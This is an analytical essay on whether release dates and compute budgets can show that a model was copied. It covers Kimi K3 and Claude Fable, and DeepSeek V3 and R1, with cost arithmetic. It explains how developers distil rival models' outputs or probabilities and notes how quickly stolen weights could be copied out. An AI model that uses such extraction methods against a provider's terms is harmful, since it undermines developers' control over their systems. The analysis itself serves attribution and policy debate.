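# Using training time and computing budgets to check where an AI model came from

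## How a model is trained, and what dates and budgets can reveal

A large language model is a computer program that writes text using billions of learned numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on data, which takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. A model's provenance consists of the weights its training started with, the data it was trained on, and who trained it. Companies now dispute provenance in public. One developer may accuse another of training on its model's answers or taking its weights, and critics sometimes suspect a company of having a stronger model than it has disclosed.

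Outsiders rarely see the logs and data lists that would settle a dispute over whether one model was copied from another, so both sides argue from dates and budgets. The accused developer may say that its model came out too soon after the rival's to be a copy. The accuser may answer that nobody could have built so good a model on so small a budget without copying. Both are timing arguments, meaning inferences about a model's origin from dates, training times or computing budgets. Whether such an argument works depends on how long each step of training takes and what kind of copying is alleged.

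### From pretraining to release

Pretraining comes first and usually takes longest. The developer starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which is unusually open about training time, reports that the Allen Institute for AI needed about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to pretrain a model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights). The Korean company SK Telecom planned on about 70 days and 512 newer chips for a much larger model, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

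Training time also has a rough upper limit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that a run longer than about nine months is not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who started later would overtake it. The estimate is loose, with an interval of six to fourteen months. Epoch AI also found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

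The last part of pretraining is often called mid-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six models, describes this stage for the largest one. After ordinary pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens, the team trained the model on about 1.9 trillion further tokens, which were chosen more carefully and included longer documents and records of AI agents at work. The team rolled the ordinary pretraining run back to an earlier saved copy 40 times. During one difficult stretch, it resumed from the same point more than 40 times before rolling back further got the run past the problem.

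Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. For the largest K2-Horizon model, these two steps took 13.3 days, not counting the gaps in which the team prepared data or waited for chips. For Olmo 3, they took about nine days, including time lost to an unstable cluster and spent trying out several settings. Its developers then continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1. A week or two is common, but post-training can take longer.

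Testing fills much of the time between training and release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. Anthropic began using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour safety review, and published the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) six weeks later, on 7 April. The company tested several snapshots (copies saved during training) and gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies.

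A release date is only the latest date on which the released version can have finished training, and it gives little idea of when training began. A model may also have more than one release date. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, opened Kimi K3 as an online service on the day Kimi's website announced it, and promised the weights by 27 July 2026. A model with a new name may also use an older base model. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, but Epoch AI explains that R1 combined new post-training with the pretraining of V3, which DeepSeek had released the month before.

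### Four ways of copying a model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher questions or tasks and fine-tunes the student on the answers, which today are mostly plain text. Any paying customer has the access needed, although providers' terms generally forbid using it to build a competing model. Nathan Lambert, a core contributor to Olmo 3, describes two common uses in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. One is to supply data throughout post-training: answers to imitate, judgements about which of two answers is better, and checks for reinforcement learning. The other is to pass on a particular skill, such as coding or mathematical reasoning.

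The training step can be short. Fine-tuning took about two days for Olmo 3, including evaluation, and 8.6 days for the largest K2-Horizon model. The K2-Horizon model's fine-tuning used about 2% as many tokens as its pretraining. Collecting the answers also takes time, and the developer still needs a base model to train. Helen Toner, who heads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation can speed up or replace parts of a training process but cannot reproduce a whole model.

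A teacher model's text can also enter much earlier than post-training. About 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data were synthetic, and SK Telecom used stronger open models, alongside its own models, to write some of the pretraining data for A.X K2. The route may be indirect, as in Lambert's example of a developer who uses a GPT model to create training data for a small program that converts PDF files to text, runs that program over many documents, and pretrains a new model on the result. It is hard to say whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT, and harder still to date any distillation.

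Distillation from token probabilities draws more from each answer. At every step a language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. After the words "the capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. A student that trains on text sees only the word "Canberra". A student that trains on the probabilities also learns which mistake is the most tempting. In the usual version, training minimises

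−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With text alone, the sum shrinks to one term, −log q of the token that the teacher happened to choose. The larger K2-Horizon models have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so the difference in information is considerable. The student therefore tends to need less text, but the developer needs far better access. Commercial services usually return text and at most the probabilities of a few leading candidates. The full set is available to someone who can run the teacher's weights, and running it over the training text adds to the computing bill.

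Anyone who has a model's weights can also train them further. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights; the largest K2-Horizon model is a 758-gigabyte download. A developer who starts from such a file skips pretraining, and may then fine-tune for a few days or train on trillions more tokens. This needs nothing else from the original training run, as the K2-Horizon team showed on its own model. Partway through pretraining, the team kept the weights, discarded the rest of the training program's saved state, switched to a new mix of data and trained on 8 trillion more tokens. Licences often permit outsiders to do the same. Disputes are usually about developers who present the result as their own work from scratch.

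Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the same head start, but with a model whose owner never published it. The theft requires a break-in or an insider. Toner says the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it difficult but possible to steal, and that theft saves the thief from needing an expert team, months of research and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying five terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about eleven hours, and the thief can do it before the model is released, so dates alone will rarely rule out theft.

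### From budgets to days

Two formulas relate what a developer discloses about a model to how long its training must have taken. Both appear, in slightly different words, in *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models.

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Days = compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

Compute here is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four. Only active parameters count, meaning those that the model uses for a given token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so only a small share of its parameters are active. The largest K2-Horizon model,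 for example, has 379 billion parameters and uses about 24 billion at a time.

The second formula divides the work by the speed of the cluster. Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform in principle. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs according to Epoch AI. Chips lose the rest while waiting for memory and for data from other chips. The last number in the formula is the number of seconds in a day.

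Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer has 2,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40% utilisation, the cluster performs about 6.9 × 10²² operations a day and the run takes 26 days. The run would take 35 days at 30% utilisation and 21 days at 50%. With twice the chips at 40% utilisation, it would take 13 days. The 26-day run uses 1.25 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), which would cost $2.5 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

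Real training runs take longer than their measured speed would imply, because clusters break down. Olmo 3's developers measured 1,960 tokens per second per chip, at 41% utilisation. At that rate, the 5.5 trillion tokens of the main pretraining stage should have taken about 32,500 chip-days. The dates that Ettinger and colleagues give imply about 40,700 chip-days, a quarter more.

Developers also do the same calculation in reverse. SK Telecom fixed the chips and the training days first, worked out how much compute they would yield, and chose the size of A.X K2 to fit that budget. The company had about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate data and enough compute to pretrain on roughly half.

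### Two forms of timing argument

Some timing arguments claim that a developer could not have copied a model because the minimum time needed to copy it is longer than the developer's access window. This window runs from the developer's first access to the alleged teacher to the end of the training stage that could use the teacher's outputs. If both figures are correct, the conclusion follows regardless of the developer's skill or honesty.

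It is hard to find a firm minimum for the training time. Suppose the developer in the example above gained access to a rival's model 20 days before it finished its own. With 2,000 chips, pretraining would have taken 26 days, so the developer cannot have trained on the rival's answers from the start of pretraining. With 4,000 chips, it could have completed pretraining in 13 days, well within the 20 days. In either case, it would have had time for a two-day round of fine-tuning on the rival's answers. The minimum therefore has to be the shortest possible time for the stage in which the copying supposedly happened, rather than the time that stage usually takes.

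Adding chips does not shorten every part of training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes each answer one token at a time, and each round of training builds on the one before. Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of R1's reinforcement learning took about 8,000 rounds, with answers averaging 4,000 tokens. Generating those 32 million tokens in sequence would take seven to eight days at 50 tokens per second, however many answers the cluster writes in parallel. This minimum applies only to that recipe, because a developer could run fewer rounds, use shorter answers, or skip reinforcement learning.

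Other timing arguments are meant to show only that a developer is unlikely to have worked independently, because the result came too quickly or too cheaply. They depend on a judgement about what independent developers can achieve and don't require a minimum time. Speed or low cost is evidence of copying only to the extent that it is more common among copiers than among independent developers.

That comparison is difficult. Epoch AI points out that the run that produces a named model is only the last step of a long and costly exploration, and that a competitor who learns from the leaders what works could reproduce their results at a fraction of the cost. A developer can learn this in several ways, such as reading published papers or hiring a rival's researchers, who Toner observes often take such knowledge with them when they change employers. A low-cost final run would look much the same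 however the developer learned what works.

It is also hard to find developers who didn't use other developers' models and could serve as a baseline. SK Telecom describes A.X K2 as trained from scratch, but other companies' models generated part of its data. Lambert says the Olmo models are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. If most developers use a teacher model's outputs, their results and speed don't show what a developer could do without such outputs.

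## The case that release dates can clear a developer: Kimi K3 and Claude Fable

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI of using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading public model, to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot's defenders replied that Fable became public on 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out. They argued that if a model of K3's size takes much longer than that to build, Moonshot cannot have built it from Fable. K3 is a good test of this reasoning because Moonshot later published enough about the model for outsiders to do most of the arithmetic.

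### The accusation and the answer

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, made the accusation on X on 22 July. He alleged that Moonshot had targeted Fable through large-scale distillation and had also obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive disputed the claim about the chips (Stan, *White House*, 2026). Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3, and Chow found that AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed it.

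Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to naming evidence when he remarked that watermarks from US models turn up in many Chinese models, according to a brief summary in Performance Golf's *Concerns Raised Over Kimi K3's Development and Use of Banned Chips* (2026). A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in its model's choice of words, and another model trained on enough of that text can pick up the pattern. A watermark unique to Fable, found in K3 by a test that others could repeat, would be far better evidence than any release date. As reported, Bessent was speaking about Chinese models in general and described no such test.

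The Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied on X the next day that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS". Xia called this Guinness World Record stuff. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the reply, spelling the name Xian. Other critics in the article called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright objection is about whether distillation is theft and has no bearing on whether it took place.

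Some of Moonshot's defenders relied less on dates. Nathan Lambert wrote, in a post that The AI Daily Brief quoted, that "China is also very good at building models". Dean Ball, who had moved from the White House to OpenAI and so had no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot, did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. The blogger thezvi, who included Ball's comment in the review *On Kimi K3*, thought that distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, had clearly contributed to that performance but clearly came nowhere near explaining all of it.

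China's Commerce Ministry also cited the release dates, complaining that the US side ignored "the extremely short interval" between the releases of Chinese and American frontier models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a translation of the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In it, the ministry says that the accusations lack any actual evidence and that many US companies have themselves distilled from Chinese models. CSET points out that the ministry denies Chinese distillation outright while describing the practice as common in both countries.

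The ministry's version of the argument is weaker than Xia's. A short interval between one American model and one Chinese model makes it harder to believe that the second came from the first, so the narrow claim about Fable and K3 might clear a developer. The broader claim that Chinese developers are regularly only a short way behind cannot, because their accusers complain of this same pattern, and a developer who distilled each American model in turn would produce it.

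Xia's dates need a small correction. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced the model on 16 July, and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) gives the same launch date. That is still 15 days after 1 July. The weights followed on 27 July, as promised, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The 15 days therefore apply to the version Moonshot put online, and the downloadable weights could have had 26, though there is no sign that Moonshot changed the model in between. More importantly, Fable had been available briefly before July, so 1 July may be the wrong day to start counting. The rest of this argument assumes Xia's figure of 15 days.

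### How many chips it would take

Converting the 15 days into a number of chips requires K3's active parameter count and its number of pretraining tokens. At launch, Moonshot disclosed 2.8 trillion total parameters and said that each token passes through 16 of the model's 896 experts. That share of the total is 50 billion, which *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gave as its estimate of the active parameters. The model card that Kimi later published with the weights gives 104 billion. The lower figure leaves out the parts of the network that every token uses, including the attention layers and two further experts that SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists as shared. The correction roughly doubles the computing needed for any given amount of data, so by the end of July the 15-day argument was about twice as strong as anyone could have shown when Xia made it.

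Moonshot's launch post and model card leave out the number of pretraining tokens, so the calculation uses a range. K3's predecessor had 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). An intermediate version, K2.5, trained on 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, according to AgentWiki. Developers usually give a larger model at least as much data as its predecessor, so 15.5 trillion is a sensible low figure for K3. The high figure of 30 trillion is a guess, which assumes that Moonshot roughly doubled the data.

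At the low end, pretraining takes 6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, performs 5.2 × 10²⁰ operations in 15 days at 40% utilisation. Pretraining in 15 days would therefore take about 18,700 of these chips.

| Pretraining tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 15 days | Chips needed to finish in 5 days | Days needed with 10,000 chips |
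|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 18,700 | 56,000 | 28 |
| 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 24,100 | 72,000 | 36 |
| 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 36,100 | 108,000 | 54 |

For utilisation between 30% and 50%, the 15-day column ranges from about 15,000 to 48,000 chips. These figures assume that nothing breaks down. Olmo 3's pretraining took a quarter more chip time than its measured speed implied, and a similar loss would raise the lowest entry in the 15-day column to about 23,000.

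Clusters of this size exist, so a 15-day run is not physically impossible. If Moonshot had the GB300 chips that US officials allege, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, 7,500 to 14,400 would be enough. Better hardware would therefore make the release date weaker evidence. However, thezvi reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the launch because it could not serve everyone. Moonshot could have been reserving chips for training, but the shortage doesn't suggest that it had tens of thousands standing idle.

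### Why fifteen days is too generous

In the 15-day column, all the time goes to pretraining, but K3 then needed elaborate post-training. According to Kimi's technical report, Moonshot first extended the model's context, the amount of text it can handle at once, from 8,000 tokens to a million over four stages of pretraining. It then fine-tuned the model and used reinforcement learning to train nine specialised versions, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort. Finally, it distilled the nine into a single model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, notes that Moonshot built all nine teacher models itself.

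Moonshot could have trained the nine versions side by side, but it had to train them before merging them. Within each version, each round of reinforcement learning had to build on the previous one, as with R1. If a version needed 500 rounds with answers of 100,000 tokens, those rounds would take more than nine days at 62 tokens per second, K3's speed at launch. Moonshot's true numbers may be quite different, and good software can overlap some of the waiting, but a model meant for long coding sessions will have needed some long training episodes.

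genaiassembling also reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, temporary virtual computers in which the model can try out its work, during K3's training and evaluation. Had Moonshot created all of them between 1 and 16 July, it would have had to start about 40 every second, day and night. It is much easier to believe that the work took months.

If post-training and testing took ten of the 15 days, pretraining would have had to finish in the other five, which would require 56,000 to 108,000 H100-class chips (see the 5-day column in the table).

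More chips also wouldn't increase the supply of Fable's outputs, which Moonshot would need before it could train a base model on them. If Moonshot wanted only a tenth of the low estimate from Fable, or 1.55 trillion tokens, it would have had to collect 1.2 million tokens a second for the full 15 days. If Fable generates text at about K3's speed, that would have taken more than 19,000 conversations running nonstop, on a service whose owner monitors for this kind of collection. Moonshot would have finished collecting on the day it launched K3. I think this is the hardest part of Xia's argument to answer, and it doesn't depend on guesses about Moonshot's hardware.

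### Signs that K3 was older than Fable

Moonshot AI's launch post supports the same conclusion without any calculations about chips. It says that an early version of K3 did most of the team's kernel optimisation (speeding up the low-level code that runs on the chips) in the late stages of development. A model that can do such work has already been through pretraining and a good deal of post-training. The post doesn't date this work, and Moonshot is not a neutral source, but it published the post six days before Kratsios made the accusation, when it had no need to defend itself.

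thezvi also gives K3's training cutoff, the point at which its knowledge of the world ends, as reportedly early 2026. A developer that began pretraining in July would probably have included more recent text. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers sometimes train on data that is months old.

Moonshot might have saved time by starting from an existing model, but K3 was the largest open model at its release, and its design matches Moonshot's earlier work. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares K3's layers with those of Kimi Linear, a much smaller Moonshot model. Full attention is used in 24 of K3's 93 layers and 7 of Kimi Linear's 27, in the same repeating pattern. If Moonshot expanded one of its own older models into K3, pretraining could have been shorter than the table implies, but that older model would also have predated Fable.

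The dates and the arithmetic together make it very unlikely that Moonshot pretrained K3 on Fable's outputs after 1 July. If it didn't, most of K3's knowledge and much of its ability must have come from elsewhere. K3's overall results fit this. A preliminary, unofficial calculation that thezvi cites puts K3 exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models in Epoch AI's combined benchmark index, so there is no sudden jump that training on Fable's outputs would explain. The trend itself may partly reflect distillation from earlier American models.

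### What the dates leave open

Xia's joke works only if distilling Fable means building a whole new model after Fable's release. Moonshot could instead have had a nearly finished K3 on 1 July and trained it a little further on Fable's answers. This extra training would take little computing. In principle, 2,000 H100-class chips could train K3 on a billion more tokens in about 13 minutes, though collecting the answers and checking the results would take days.

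The order of Moonshot's post-training makes it somewhat harder to fit in training on Fable's text. The natural place for that text was the fine-tuning on example answers, which came before the nine rounds of specialised training and the merger. If Moonshot had used Fable there, it would have had to complete all the later stages in what remained of the 15 days. A small extra training pass at the end would have avoided this constraint.

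Moonshot could also have used Fable as a judge. The researcher Gavin Leech, whom thezvi quotes, guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. He guessed that only 3 of those 15 points came from imitating Claude's outputs, and the other 12 from using leading models to grade Moonshot's own synthetic data or to pick the best of several answers. A judge would be easy to add late, because a developer that already uses an older Claude model for this can switch to Fable on the day it comes out, without restarting anything.

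The dates are even less useful for ruling out other teachers. Officials accused Moonshot of distilling several American models, and earlier versions of Claude had been on sale long enough to contribute to any stage of K3's training. Proof that K3 was not trained on Fable's outputs would therefore not refute the accusation about the other models.

### A model that sometimes calls itself Claude

Soon after the launch, users noticed that K3 sometimes gave its name as Claude. One user in thezvi's review put the rate at 10%, and *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) gives 15%. The AI Daily Brief mentions that it happened when someone had only asked about the weather in New York. The rates depend on what people ask and how, so the difference between 10% and 15% means little.

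A language model has no memory of who trained it, so it gives the name that its training has made likely. Developers normally use post-training to make that name their own. When K3 calls itself Claude, it has probably been influenced by text in which an assistant does the same. That text could have come from deliberate distillation, from web pages, where people have posted conversations with Claude for years, or from data that another company's model produced. The slip is more likely if Moonshot trained K3 on many of Claude's answers, so it is evidence of distillation, but nobody has measured how much more likely.

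K3 calling itself Claude is almost no evidence about Fable in particular. Every version of Claude has the same name, so a K3 that had learned from an older Claude would make the same mistake. A careful distiller could also delete the name from the data, so a model that never calls itself Claude might still have been distilled from Fable.

Users also found subtler resemblances. The researcher Jan Betley reported in the same review that K3, like Claude, gives lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the question involves investing in Anthropic. Another user noticed that K3 tends to end its reasoning with decisions about formatting, as Claude does. A model is less likely to pick up these traits by accident than a name, so they strengthen the case that Claude's text played some part in K3's training. Implicating Fable would require a trait that K3 shares with Fable but not with older Claude models.

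One proposed trait of that kind was weakness at finding software flaws. A security tester found K3 surprisingly poor at this, and thezvi considered whether it might be because Fable refuses such tasks and so gave Moonshot no answers to copy. But another user in the discussion had seen the same weakness in open-weight models generally. Kimi's technical report also describes K3 finding 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while often failing to turn flaws into working attacks. That record fits a model with limited training on long security tasks at least as well as it fits one trained on Fable's answers.

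### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Even if the release dates clear K3, they do not clear its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced that model on 23 October 2026, when Fable had been public for 114 days. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a post-trained version of K3. The 15-day argument depends on the time a long pretraining run takes, and Moonshot did not need another such run because it already had the base model.

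An outside company showed how quickly others could train K3 further. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) reported in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that their firm, Applied Compute, had used reinforcement learning to turn K3 into a coding agent. They published the report on 28 August, 32 days after K3's weights came out. The firm had to rebuild parts of its training software to handle the model's size. Moonshot had already built software for the purpose and had more than three times as long.

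The new version improved most where post-training usually helps most. In independent tests that Franzen reports, K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, compared with 13% for K3. The gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions (47% to 52%), and on a test of research physics (23% to 25%). Either training on Fable's answers or more of Moonshot's own reinforcement learning could produce this pattern.

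The security results also modestly support Moonshot's case. K3.1 Pro scored 95% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, up from 58%. If Fable still refused much of this work, its answers are an unlikely source of that gain. This argument depends on which requests Fable refused, so it would be equally strong if K3.1 Pro had come out a year later.

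## The case that low cost and speed point to copying: DeepSeek

Moonshot's defenders argued that the company had too little time to copy Fable, whereas DeepSeek's critics argued that it had achieved too much, too cheaply and too quickly, to have worked alone. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had built R1 from the base model of V3, and less than four weeks before R1's release it had put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. American companies were spending far more, and US technology shares fell sharply.

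Within days, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, told Fox News on 28 January that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Neither published the evidence at the time.

The US government later made low cost an explicit part of the accusation. Michael Kratsios wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory released on 8 September, alleges that DeepSeek has run organised distillation campaigns since at least 2024 to train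 V3 and R1. It also alleges that companies which distil on this scale develop models much faster and spend less.

The U.S. agencies also say the $5.6 million figure "is misleading as it does not include the true cost of the data" that they allege DeepSeek gained through distillation (quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*). The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment.

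### What a copier saves

The developer of a new capability pays for a long search that includes failed experiments, people to write and grade example answers, and months of work by expensive researchers. Each answer from the finished model contains a little of what the search found, so a rival that trains on enough of those answers can skip much of the search.

DeepSeek has shown with its own models how well distillation works. It fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 examples it produced while building R1, and they became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own. Nobody in this dispute doubts that distillation can be quick and cheap.

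The accusers then reason backwards, from a cheap result to its probable cause. In terms of odds:

odds of copying, given the result = prior odds × P(result if copied) ÷ P(result if independent)

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* starts from the contrast between R1's performance and its reported price of about $6 million, far below what the leading American developers had spent. If 80% of copiers could achieve that performance on that budget, but only 20% of independent developers could, the result would multiply the odds of copying by four. If 60% of independent developers could, the odds would rise by only a third. These percentages are invented, but the accusers' case does depend on few independent developers being able to do it.

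That comparison is between the cost of one training run and the total American companies had invested. Judging how surprising V3 was requires knowing what the $5.6 million paid for.

### Checking V3's budget

DeepSeek disclosed enough in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for anyone to check the figure. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The compute is therefore

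6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the compute by this gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. An H800 can perform up to about 990 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek achieved roughly 35% of the peak. On 2,048 chips, pretraining would take 1,301 hours, or 54 days.

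All of this is ordinary. If anything, DeepSeek used its chips poorly. It did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI assumed a slower variant of the H800 and got 23%. At 50% of the faster chip's 8-bit peak, pretraining would have taken 0.92 million GPU-hours, about a third of what DeepSeek reported. A developer trying to pass off an impossible budget would be unlikely to report so much more computing time than the chips required. Epoch AI thought the puzzle was why the run had been so expensive.

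Communication between chips probably explains the low utilisation. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight of 256 experts in most of its layers, and most of those experts sit on other chips. Epoch AI calculated that just delivering the tokens to their experts meant moving about 10²⁰ bytes, which would take more than 11 days over the cluster's slower network. The results then have to come back, and the whole exchange has to happen again when the training program corrects the weights. With a naive approach, the traffic alone could have taken longer than the 54 days. DeepSeek wrote software that moved data while the chips were calculating, and it steered tokens towards experts on nearby chips. We would expect low utilisation if these measures only partly solved the problem.

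DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly its pretraining total of 2.664 million. DeepSeek therefore probably calculated the total from a measured speed instead of reading it from a log. In that case the figure would omit time lost to breakdowns, which added a quarter to Olmo 3's pretraining. But DeepSeek also states that pretraining took less than two months and never had to return to an earlier saved copy, so the omitted time could add only about a tenth to the total, or around half a million dollars to the cost.

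### R1's $294,000

R1's cost came out later. DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on the model in Nature on 17 September 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and its supplementary material gives the costs. The same researchers included that material in a longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The table below combines R1's costs with V3's. The dollar figures are based on DeepSeek's assumption that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

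| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54 days on 2,048 chips |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days on 2,048 chips |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours on 2,048 chips |
| R1-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 101,000 | $202,000 | 8.3 days on 512 chips |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 | not given |
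| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 3.3 days on 512 chips |

The times for V3's last two stages assume that DeepSeek used the whole cluster. R1-Zero was an experimental predecessor of R1, and DeepSeek used its answers as raw material for R1's training data.

The last three rows add up to the $294,000. They cover the final training of R1-Zero and R1 and the creation of one dataset. They leave out V3's base model, from which R1-Zero and R1 were trained, and trial runs on a smaller model with about 30 billion parameters. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that the $294,000 is in addition to about $6 million for the base model, although its subheading says that DeepSeek made R1 "for $300,000". Comparing $294,000 with the full cost of an American model therefore overstates the gap by a factor of about twenty.

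### What the figures omit

DeepSeek never claimed that $5.576 million was V3's full cost. The technical report states that the sum excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, training methods and data. The sum also excludes salaries and any full-sized runs that failed. The $2 an hour is an assumed rent, so the price of buying the hardware is missing too. At a rough guess of $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million, and outside estimates of DeepSeek's total stock are much larger.

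V3's budget also omits the training of a teacher model. DeepSeek says that during V3's post-training, it distilled reasoning ability into V3 from an early model in the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage can hardly include training the teacher, since R1-Zero later took 101,000. The agencies are therefore right that a student's budget can leave out the compute used to train its teacher, though in this case the teacher was DeepSeek's own model.

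The agencies' complaint, however, is about American teacher models, and OpenAI's prices give a rough estimate of what the missing data could have cost. DeepSeek's fine-tuning set for R1 has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. If DeepSeek had bought the entire set from o1 at OpenAI's price of $60 per million output tokens, it would have paid about $260,000. It could not have done exactly this, because OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden. That amount would almost double R1's budget and add less than 5% to V3's.

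So including the purchase price of the data cannot change the order of magnitude of the $5.6 million figure. The agencies may be using "true cost" to mean what American developers had spent to make their models able to give such answers. That could be an enormous sum, and it is reasonable to point out that DeepSeek would not have paid it. But that complaint is about who paid for the research, and it does not change the figure for DeepSeek's own chips. The remark is also not evidence of distillation, since it applies only if DeepSeek did distil.

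### Whether a low budget is evidence of copying

The arithmetic is evidence against the suspicion, common in early 2025, that DeepSeek had lied about its costs. Epoch AI found no sign of under-reporting. A consistent budget shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 with the chips and in the time it described. It gives no information about the data, because compute is calculated from the number of tokens, and training on a token takes the same compute whether it comes from a Chinese novel or from GPT-4.

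This also weakens the accusers' case. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens makes up 96% of the $5.576 million, and DeepSeek paid for all of it. Copying would mainly have saved DeepSeek money on research and human-written examples, which the figure leaves out. The published total would have been much the same whether DeepSeek wrote every fine-tuning example itself or took every one from OpenAI, so the figure that started the argument provides almost no evidence about whether DeepSeek copied.

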